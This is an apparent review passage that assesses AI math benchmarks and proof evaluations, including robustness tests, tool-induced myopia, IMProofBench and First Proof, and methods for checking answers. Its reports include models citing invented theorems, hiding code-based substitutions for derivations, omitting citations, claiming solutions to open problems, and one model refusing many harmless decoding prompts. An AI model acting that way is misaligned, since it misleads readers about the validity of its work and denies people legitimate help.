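| Consistency score | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Complete failure rate | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Confusion rate | 1/5 = 20% | 1/5 = 20% |

Both models have the same accuracy, but it is easier to learn when to trust model B. Model A's results on problems 2 and 4 don't count toward any of the three rates, so the rates don't have to add up to 100%.

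The consistency score also depends on the number of versions of each problem. If a model has an independent 90% chance of solving each version, it solves all of them 59% of the time when there are five versions, but only 12% of the time when there are 20. So consistency scores from different benchmarks are not comparable unless the benchmarks use the same number of versions per problem.

Imani and colleagues tested nine models, all now old. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which a model got every part right.

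| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Complete failure | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.5% | 42.4% | 18.2% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.5% | 34.4% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.7% | 37.7% | 15.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 54.2% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.7% | 33.3% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.2% | 20.6% | 14.3% | 19.1% |
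| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 34.5% | 17.5% | 30.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 5.7% | 41.5% | 15.1% |

Claude solved every version of 42.4% of the problems, no version of 18.2%, and only some versions of the remaining 39.4%. Imani and colleagues single out its consistency, but these rates seem to come from very few problems. The smallest numbers of problems that fit the percentages are 33 for Claude and 32 for Gemini, which would mean Claude solved every version of 14 out of 33 problems and Gemini 11 out of 32. That difference is too small to rank them.

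Wording hardly mattered on average. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was between 63.5% and 64.9% for each of three phrasings. New numbers, on the other hand, can make a problem harder even though the formula stays the same. In one template, a motor draws a current *I* at a voltage *V* and lifts a weight *F* through a distance *d* in time *t*. The last part asks for the motor's resistance,

*R* = (*IV* − *Fd*/*t*)/*I*².

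In one version, the two powers in the bracket are 3033.6 and 881.0 watts, and a 1% error in the second power changes *R* by 0.4%. In another version, they are 1983.6 and 1891.6 watts, and the same error changes *R* by about 21%. A model that rounds its intermediate results could therefore pass the first version and fail the second while using the same physics in both. The paper's illustration gives 0.31 ohms for the second version, while its formula gives 0.30.

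### Memorized patterns or harder calculation

The two main explanations for lower scores on variants are that a model has memorized a familiar problem or its solution and cannot adapt it, or that it knows the method but makes more mistakes because the variant takes more work. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, lengthening a solution from 20 steps to 60 lowers the chance that the whole solution is right from 82% to 55%. That 27-point drop, which involves no memorization, is about as large as the average drop in ASyMOB.

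SymPy's success rate fell from 100% to 39.2% on the variants. Because SymPy does not rely on memorized benchmark answers, the variants' greater difficulty must be part of the explanation. However, SymPy's methods differ from a language model's, so the variants may not be equally hard for a model.

The best evidence in ASyMOB that familiarity matters is that accuracy fell when every symbol was replaced with 1, even though the calculation was almost the same as in the seed. Other results fit the second explanation better. The models often did worse with numbers than with symbols, although both make the seed look unfamiliar. Most models also did worse with several easy expressions equal to 1 than with a single hard one. The models could simplify each expression on its own, so the amount of material seems to have caused more trouble than any single expression.

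Shalyt and colleagues suggest that the best models may have moved from memorized patterns to genuine mathematical understanding. The three models that scored highest without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, are all reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.3% of the full set, while DeepSeek-V3, which was developed from the same base model, solved 45.4%. Since the two learned from largely the same text, memorizing that text can hardly explain the 33-point gap. R1's additional training and longer reasoning are more likely causes.

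*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) replaces small numbers with other small numbers to keep the arithmetic from getting harder. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the total is 48 + 48/2 = 72. In the variant, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 30 + 30/5 = 36.

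The variants came from problems that GPT-OSS (120B) had solved. GPT-OSS solved 87.8% of the GSM8K variants, DeepSeek-R1 (70B) 80.6% and Gemma 4 (31B) 74.2%. Barker and colleagues describe these as falls of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%. But DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma had not solved all the original problems, so their falls should be measured from a lower starting point. Gemma had solved at most 1,627 of the 1,885 original problems, or 86%, so its fall was probably no more than about 12 points, and DeepSeek-R1's no more than about 7 by the same calculation.

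On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter problems, all three models solved over 96% of the variants. Memorization doesn't obviously explain why the models had trouble only with the longer GSM8K problems. Some GSM8K variants may have been faulty, since only 39% passed the automatic checks, compared with more than 93% for the other two collections. GPT-OSS also averaged 26 seconds on original GSM8K problems and 8 seconds on variants, which suggests that something other than the numbers changed between the runs.

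Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of length from that of familiarity more cleanly in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They gave models several unrelated AIME problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Its wording and numbers stayed the same, but every open-weight model, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on it after working through the others. Memorization can't explain this, because a memorized problem would be equally familiar whether it came first or fourth.

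Length and difficulty therefore seem to cause much of the drop in scores on variants, though familiar wording seems to have some effect too. A better test of memorization would use variants that are no longer than the original and need equally easy arithmetic. Researchers would also have to run the original as many times as the variants. If they choose only problems that a model solved once, some of those successes will have been luck, and the score will fall on the next run even if the problems stay the same.

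### Results for models from 2026

Golikov and colleagues also tested models with 13 changes to the text of AIME problems that don't change the mathematics, such as reversing the words or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to decode the text. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for the open model Qwen3-30B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mainly because it refused many of the prompts. The results largely reflect how well models decode the text. Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth in rows, but 65% when it ran up and down in columns. With a code interpreter, a model could undo either change in a few lines of Python.

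Štefánik and colleagues give examples of larger falls on single olympiad problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another problem fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors were added. They chose these cases to show that their variants can mislead strong models, so the figures are not averages. All the published percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts each. If so, a fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

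In the challenge built on these problems, researchers predict which correct answers are robust. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) classifies a problem that a model always solves as "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 10 points under each of seven kinds of change, and as "spurious" if the largest fall is at least 25 points. Taking the largest of seven falls exaggerates fragility. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving every version and makes ten attempts at each. If it happens to solve the original ten times, there is still about a 40% chance that it will solve at least one of the seven changed versions seven times or fewer. The problem would then count as spurious even though none of the changes had any effect.

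Some researchers deliberately make problems harder. *RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and most other models did worse on competition problems rewritten this way. Such tests show the limits of a model's ability, but a lower score on a harder problem isn't evidence that the model was unreliable on the original.

Earlier tests summarized by Kutakh suggested that code helps with some changes to a problem but not others. Making the numbers in GSM8K much larger lowered accuracy by about 14% with PAL and about 70% with prose. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy more for methods that used programs (41% to 44%) than for prose (32% to 39%).

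Kutakh then tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original GSM8K problems and GSM-Symbolic variants. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% with prose, from 97.2% to 95.5% with PAL, and from 96.4% to 95.0% when the model wrote and ran code one step at a time. The model solved the original but not the variant in 18 pairs with prose, 31 with PAL and 25 with step-by-step code. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096).

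Many of the 1,000 pairs share a template, and a single template could account for about half of PAL's 13 additional failures and all seven additional failures of the step-by-step method. Both code methods failed on nine of this template's 11 variants, while prose failed on two. In the template, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". If this means 40 fewer than the 60 he bought, he ends up with 200 items. If it means 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, he ends up with 240. Python would add up either version correctly, so the result depends on how the model interprets the sentence.

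## Correct answers with missing or faulty arguments

The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41². The formula equals *n*(*n* + 1) + 41, so when *n* + 1 is 41, both terms are multiples of 41. A program that tests only the values from 0 to 39 finds no exception, and a model that relies on its output might wrongly state that the formula always gives a prime.

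On many competition problems that ask for the largest possible value of something, a model can try cases with a program and report the largest value it found. The answer may well be right, and it then counts fully toward final-answer accuracy, but the solution gives no argument ruling out a larger value among the untested cases. In the SageMath study, GPT-5.5 also got its formula with Motzkin numbers by matching computed cases. This may be enough for someone who needs only a likely answer rather than a proof.

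### Tool-induced myopia

*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) calls this failure tool-induced myopia. The model calls its code interpreter correctly and the code runs without error, but the model limits its reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also gives the necessary derivation.

One example asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few pairings by hand and found the set from 6 to 11, since 6 · 9 + 7 · 8 = 10 · 11. It then ran a script that tried every pairing for each starting number up to a limit. The script also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". That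 is correct, but its solution doesn't rule out starting numbers above the limit.

The researchers measured the problem with PYMATH, a collection they built of 1,679 competition problems for which Python code is helpful but not sufficient. About 86% come from Omni-MATH, and the rest from OlympiadBench, OlympicArena and the AIME. The researchers selected them using GPT-5, which labeled each problem by whether code would help and whether code alone would solve it. Two of the researchers checked 40 problems, and only 76% of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels were confirmed by both, so a sizable minority of PYMATH may not fit the description.

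The researchers tested seven models on 1,000 of the problems, with and without a code interpreter. They measured final-answer accuracy and, only for problems with a correct final answer, used three measures of reasoning. For the win rate, GPT-5 compares a model's solutions to the same problem with and without the interpreter, rates their errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and calculation, and picks the one with less severe errors. The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that GPT-5 can't find in the model's solution. The step score comes from a smaller model trained to judge individual steps.

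Each cell below gives the percentage without code, then with code.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
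| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, the models got more correct answers with code but did worse on all three measures of reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that models consistently reason worse when they have the tool.

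### How strong the evidence is

The results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests. The judge, GPT-5, preferred the solutions with code for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These two also account for more than four fifths of the total gain in accuracy. The other five gained only 1.3 points on average, so code gave them little benefit to weigh against any loss in reasoning.

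The abstract reports that models without tools win up to 41.5% more often. This figure is the ratio of GPT-4.1-mini's win rates, 58.6% without tools and 41.4% with them, which differ by 17.2 percentage points. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4 won about 42% more often *with* the tool.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The paper doesn't specify whether both answers in a comparison had to be correct. If they did, there were at most 246 comparisons for GPT-4.1 and 243 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, too few to distinguish win rates of 54.4% and 52.7% from an even split. The preference for solutions without code would then be clear only for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude, the preference for solutions with code would be equally clear.

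If only one of the two answers had to be correct, the judge also compared correct solutions with wrong ones. Those comparisons would favor the version that solved more problems, which might explain why the two models with the largest gains in accuracy were also the two that did better with code. They could also hide a real loss in the quality of those models' arguments.

The paper doesn't say that the researchers used the same problems for both versions when they calculated the miss rate and the step score. This matters most for o4-mini, which solved about 451 problems without code and 644 with it. Suppose the 644 include all of the 451, and o4-mini's solutions to those 451 lack 45.5% of the reference steps both with and without code. If its solutions to the other 193 problems, which are probably harder, lack 52.5%, the average with code rises to the published 47.6% even though the reasoning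 on the shared problems hasn't changed.

This explanation is weaker for GPT-5, which solved only 44 more problems with code. Even if its solutions to those 44 lacked every reference step, its miss rate would have risen from 38.8% to about 42.5%, which is below the observed 43.8%. The explanation doesn't work for GPT-4.1-mini, which solved fewer problems with code but still had a higher miss rate. Unless these two models solved quite different problems with and without code, they provide the best evidence for a real effect.

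The measures also have weaknesses. Even without code, correct solutions lacked 46% of the reference steps, probably in part because a problem can have several valid solutions. The step score was highest for GPT-4.1-mini and lowest for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite other research in which such scoring models struggled with long solutions from advanced models.

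GPT-5 was one of the seven models tested, and it also selected the problems, judged the solutions and looked for missing steps. Each comparison was between two solutions by the same model, so a preference by GPT-5 for its own writing would not obviously bias the results. But a preference for written derivations over numerical evidence would affect the results for all seven models, and measuring that effect would require human judges.

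### More tool calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the solutions by number of tool calls (0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more). For most models, solutions with more calls lost more often to the version without code and had a higher miss rate and a lower step score. The trend sometimes reversed in the last group, which had few solutions. The length and complexity of the code were not significantly related to the miss rate.

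They interpret the trend as models relying more on the tool and reasoning less. But harder problems could explain both the extra calls and the weaker arguments, as with the long runs in the SageMath study. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit their interpretation well. It ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, and had the best win rate with code, but its step score fell by 20 points, the largest fall of any model. Researchers could separate the two explanations by limiting the number of calls on the same set of problems and checking whether the arguments improve.

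When the models used code, GPT-5 found fewer algebra and arithmetic mistakes but more faults in logic, assumptions and strategy in nearly all of them. Fewer solutions were free of errors. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues saw a similar shift in SymCode's wrong answers. The PYMATH result concerns solutions with correct answers, so checking the final number would not reveal these faults.

The researchers then read 70 solutions themselves and found tool-induced myopia in 38 of them (54.3%). They chose solutions that their measures had marked as high risk, so this percentage is not an estimate of how common the problem is overall. For each model, they took the ten solutions with the highest miss rates among those that had a correct answer, had lost to the version without code and contained errors according to the step-scoring model. They did not read a comparable group of solutions without code,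 so it is unclear how many of those would have had similar gaps.

When weaker models used a program's result in place of a derivation, their solutions often included phrases such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show". GPT-5 tended to make this substitution without mentioning it, so a reader would have to compare the solution with the code to find it.

### Two remedies

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. In the simpler one, they added a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

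The other is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favor the preferred one. The preferred responses came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. GPT-4.1 created the rejected ones by rewriting parts of these solutions to rely on the program's output and skip steps. Both responses in a pair reached the same correct answer.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate against the ordinary version with code | Step score |
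|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| With code | 27.0% | 49.9% | | 85.9% |
| With code and added sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With code and preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The added sentence lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, most of the gain from the tool. According to the paper, the sentence raised the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but these figures are against different opponents. The ordinary version with code won 45.6% of the time against the version without code, while the prompted version won 52.7% of the time against the ordinary version with code. Two equally good versions would each win half the time, so the improvement in the second comparison is 2.7 points, which could be chance.

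Preference training did better. Its win rate of 58.2% is probably more than chance, and it had the lowest miss rate in the table. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, or six problems out of 1,000. Both remedies also had lower step scores than the untreated version with code, so these measures give conflicting evidence about whether the reasoning improved.

Some of the improvement may be in wording. The instructions for writing the rejected responses suggested phrases such as "a straightforward numerical check shows that", so the model could have learned to avoid these phrases without learning to supply the missing argument. A test with human graders on problems that require a full proof would help settle this.

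### When a computation is a proof

A computation proves a claim if it covers every case and checks each one correctly. For example, testing *n*² + *n* + 41 for every integer *n* from 0 to 39 proves that the formula gives a prime for all 40 values.

The same tests, combined with a short argument about remainders, also prove that *n*² + *n* + 41 has no prime factor below 41 for any whole number *n*. For example, whether 7 divides *n*² + *n* + 41 depends only on the remainder when *n* is divided by 7, so testing *n* = 0 to 6 covers every case. In the same way, testing the 37 numbers from *n* = 0 to 36 is enough for every prime up to 37. The values in this range are all primes of at least 41, so no smaller prime divides *n*² + *n* + 41 for any *n*.

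The problem with six consecutive integers has a similar proof. If the first integer is *n*, there are 15 ways to form three pairs and three choices for the product that equals the sum of the other two, which gives 45 equations. Each has 2*n*² on one side and *n*² on the other, so it is quadratic and has at most two solutions. A CAS can solve all 45 exactly, and the only positive whole-number solutions are *n* = 1, 2 and 6. Gemini had already worked through three of these equations by hand. Solving the other 42 would have proved its answer, but its script only tested values of *n* up to a limit.

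In another PYMATH problem, a chess king starts in a corner of a 7 × 7 board and can't move within its column. The task is to find the largest number of cells it can visit without repeating any, which is 43. o4-mini asserted that a counting argument gives this maximum and mentioned a computer search for a path of that length. Finding such a path proves that the king can visit 43 cells but doesn't rule out 44.

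Because the board is finite, searching every path would also prove the maximum, but a short argument is enough. Every move takes the king to a neighboring column, so its path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns have 21 cells in total. The king can therefore visit at most 22 cells in the odd columns, so its path has at most 21 + 22 = 43 cells.

Mathematicians have long accepted proofs that rely on exhaustive computation. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map by reducing the problem to well over a thousand configurations and checking them by computer. Such a proof needs correct code and an argument that the list of cases is complete. A reader therefore has to see the program as well as its output, unless a proof assistant has checked the whole argument.

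The PYMATH measures can't reliably distinguish this kind of proof from an incomplete search. A complete computation could have a high miss rate because the reference solution uses a different method. The filter should have removed problems that code alone can solve, but it was not very accurate.

### IMProofBench

Mathematicians can judge an argument directly if they grade the whole proof. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collects research-level problems that require a proof. In the first version, from September 2025, GPT-5 did best on proofs, with complete solutions to 22% of the problems. The current version has 77 problems. Models can use Python, SageMath, web search and a command line with other algebra systems. Each problem's author grades the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them.

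GPT-5.4 completely solved an estimated 49% of the 62 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 32% each. Mathematicians had graded only 39 of GPT-5.4's answers, so Schmitt and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the missing grades. The standard error is about 7 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The problems also changed between versions, so the rise from 22% to 49% is only a rough measure of progress.

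Many of the problems have follow-up questions with a definite answer. On the 40 problems with both a proof and follow-up questions, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the follow-up questions. Across the models, the correlation between the final-answer score and the proof grade was 0.51, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicts the other. Final answers are therefore a useful but rough guide to the quality of a proof.

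One problem asks for a closed formula for the number *N*₍g₎ of certain graphs, and then for *N*₃, *N*₈ and *N*₁₀₀₀₀. One model gave a formula that still contained a sum from 1 to *g* and received two of the three points. A program can calculate all three numbers from such a formula, so checking only the numbers would not reveal that the model had failed to find a closed formula.

Logical errors were the most common fault, and the graders found them in 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions. About 10% of all solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a concept. Often a proof had only one false claim or unjustified simplification, but it made the problem much easier, and the model confidently called it a "well-known result". Different models sometimes took the same false shortcut, so agreement between two models is not strong evidence that a proof is correct. The models also almost always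 claimed to have a solution, even for open problems.

When several mathematicians graded the same answers, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time. The difference in score between a complete solution and one with a small gap may therefore depend on the grader.

IMProofBench also provides evidence that code can distract a model. On the follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored 51.9% without tools and 60.3% with web search, but only 50.4% with web search and a code interpreter. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that the model treated mathematical problems as programming tasks. This fits the idea of tool-induced myopia, but here the final answers suffered too. However, Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained 9.5 to 14.4 points from the full set of tools.

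### First Proof in 2026

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions have not yet appeared anywhere. The first round, in February 2026, was open to anyone and had no formal grading. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the systems together solved at least six of ten problems, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and it was unclear how much people had helped. For some problems, OpenAI submitted the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

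The organizers ran the later rounds themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each system had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem, without human help. It could call AI models over the internet and fetch some material, such as research papers. About 30 experts reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning an expert could fix any error without another review.

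The third round, in October, used ten new problems and a different scoring system. First Proof (2026) published the results on October 14. Several entries are harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models repeatedly and have them check or improve the work.

| System | Main model | Round | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | June | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | June | 5 |
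| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | No harness | June | 5 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | June | 1 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | October | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | No harness | October | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | October | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | October | 0 |

At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems in June and for all ten in October. ProofCouncil might have solved a seventh problem in June, but errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns, the two rounds can't simply be combined, because both the problems and the scoring changed. With only ten problems in each round, a difference of one or two solutions is also weak evidence that one system is better than another.

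A harness can improve a proof, but at a high cost. In October, ProofCouncil cost $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra on its own cost $36. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than the model alone, so extra model calls don't guarantee better results.

The First Proof reviews help identify the faults that remain in strong systems' arguments, but the rounds don't measure what a computer algebra system adds. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search in October, but First Proof did not run the same systems without tools.

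### What the reviewers found

Abouzaid and colleagues report that solutions in June often gave routine steps in great detail but rushed through the hardest part. On a problem about matroids, structures that generalize independence, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on standard arguments that were not sufficient and cited works that did not support the claim.

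Some of the citations were invented. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such result, and then easily derived the answer from the theorem. The logic after the quotation was valid, so a reader could find the fault only by looking up the reference.

ChatGPT made a subtler error in a problem about a random process. Its proof needed a property to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The missing cases were the main difficulty of the problem. The reviewers noted that a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

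Software checks could have exposed a few of the faults, though they would not have supplied correct proofs. In Momus's solution to the geometry problem, the reviewers found an inequality that could not hold at every size, because doubling all lengths multiplied one side by 16 and the other by 32. A CAS can make this substitution immediately. On a probability problem, the UCLA system relied on a false lemma. The reviewers constructed a counterexample, and a numerical search might have found one too.

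A correct proof could still have serious citation faults. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. ProofCouncil followed his paper almost line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, calling the lack of citations in the systems' answers "egregious". Missing references also make a proof harder to check, because the reader can't compare a doubtful step with its source.

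Citations had improved by October, but they were adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. The writing was also often poor. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct.

The October round also changed the incentive to bluff. Reviewers scored correctness from −1 to 1 and gave 0 for a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, this matches the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 50%. Siege left five problems unanswered and solved three of the five it attempted. Humanize solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

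Checking a proof takes much more work than producing one. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the June reviewers spent two days of intensive work on 39 solutions, and quotes Williams calling the task "painful" and "thankless". AI systems now produce far more than that. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error, and fourteen were revised. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because experts cannot check hundreds of research papers in a few days.

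## Checking a single answer without an answer key

People who ask a model about their own problem usually have no reference answer. They can still test the result in several ways, which differ in cost and in the errors they expose. Take this problem: for nonzero real numbers *a* and *b*, find

*I*(*a*, *b*) = ∫₀^∞ d*x* / ((*x*² + *a*²)(*x*² + *b*²)).

Suppose a model's code declares *a* and *b* positive, and the model answers π/(2*ab*(*a* + *b*)). This is right if *a* and *b* are both positive and wrong otherwise. The integral contains only *a*² and *b*², so changing the sign of *a* can't change its value. The correct answer is π/(2|*ab*|(|*a*| + |*b*|)).

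The table lists eight checks, roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the problem against the code | A changed condition, limit or unknown | A misreading that the reader shares |
| Substitute a solution back | A false solution | A missing solution |
| Differentiate an antiderivative | A mistake in the antiderivative | A mistake at the limits of integration |
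| Try small and extreme cases | A wrong constant, sign or rate of growth | An error outside the chosen cases |
| Evaluate at random points in high precision | Most wrong formulas, within the range tested | A failure outside that range |
| Solve by a second method | A slip in the first derivation | A misreading common to both |
| Use a second CAS | A bug in the first system | A shared bug, or the same wrong input |
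| Write a formal proof | Any invalid step | A formal statement that differs from the problem |

### Rereading, differentiating and substituting

The problem allows *a* and *b* to be any nonzero real numbers, but the code contains `positive=True`. A reader who compares the two phrase by phrase can find the error in a minute, but one who thinks of *a* and *b* as lengths may miss it, as the model did.

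The next check concerns the model's antiderivative,

*F*(*x*) = [arctan(*x*/*a*)/*a* − arctan(*x*/*b*)/*b*] / (*b*² − *a*²).

The derivative of arctan(*x*/*a*)/*a* is 1/(*x*² + *a*²), so *F*′ equals the original function whenever *a*² and *b*² differ. For example, both are 1/50 at *x* = 1, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. *F* passes this test for negative *a* too. The model made its mistake one line later, when it used π/2 as the limit of arctan(*x*/*a*) as *x* grows, because the limit is −π/2 for negative *a*.

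Substitution is the equivalent check for equations. Suppose the user also wants every *b* for which *I*(2, *b*) = π/60. The model's formula leads to *b*² + 2*b* − 15 = 0, with the roots 3 and −5. Both satisfy this quadratic, so substituting them into it does not test the formula. In the original integral, *b* = 3 gives π/60, but *b* = −5 gives π/140, so −5 is a false solution. Substituting the model's two roots does not reveal the other true solution, −3.

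### Special cases and random values

For *a* = *b* = 1, the integral and the formula both equal π/4. If the model had integrated over the whole line instead of half of it, it would have doubled the answer, and this case would have exposed the error. For *a* = 1000 and *b* = 1, the first factor is close to a million wherever the second contributes significantly to the integral, so the integral should be close to π/2 divided by a million. The formula matches this estimate to within 0.1%.

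These cases all pass because *a* and *b* are positive in each. With *a* = −2 and *b* = 3 the formula gives −π/12, which is impossible because the function is positive everywhere. With *a* = −3 and *b* = 3 the formula divides by zero. It is therefore better to choose test cases from the wording of the problem than from the code.

Checking a small case can also expose a mistake in a published benchmark. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses a problem that gives the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* as *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The pair *x* = 0, *y* = 1 solves the first equation, but it makes the left side of the second √3, or about 1.73. This matches none of the powers on the right, which are 1, 3.73 and larger numbers. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

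Testing a formula at random values can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. At *a* = −1.7 and *b* = 0.6, numerical integration gives about 0.6696, while the formula gives about 1.4000. The formula's value is positive and plausible, so only the comparison shows that it is wrong. If a program draws each sign at random, the faulty formula passes one trial in four and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten in a row, but it always passes if the program draws only positive values.

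High precision matters because two different numbers can be very close. The integral of (sin *x*)/*x* from 0 to infinity is π/2. It stays exactly π/2 when the function is multiplied by sin(*x*/3)/(*x*/3), then also by sin(*x*/5)/(*x*/5), and so on up to *x*/13. With the next factor, for *x*/15, the integral falls short of π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. The seven earlier cases and a check to ten decimal places would both suggest that this integral is also π/2, but a calculation with 30 digits would show the difference.

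### The Schwartz–Zippel bound

For polynomials, there is a proven limit on how often a random test can miss an error. Let *P* be a polynomial of degree *d* that is not identically zero, and let a program choose each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set *S* of numbers. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma states that

probability that *P* = 0 at the chosen point ≤ *d*/|*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of elements in *S*. To test whether two polynomials are equal, one takes *P* to be their difference. With degree 10 and a million possible values per variable, a false identity passes a trial at most once in 100,000. It passes three independent trials at most once in 10¹⁵.

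With one variable, the bound holds because a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. With two, *P* is a polynomial in *x* whose coefficients are polynomials in *y*. The coefficient of the highest power, *xᵏ*, is a polynomial *c*(*y*) of degree at most *d* − *k*, so a random *y* makes it zero with probability at most (*d* − *k*)/|*S*|. If *c*(*y*) isn't zero, fixing *y* leaves a polynomial in *x* of degree *k*, and a random *x* is a root with probability at most *k*/|*S*|. These two bounds add up to *d*/|*S*|, and the same argument works for each further variable.

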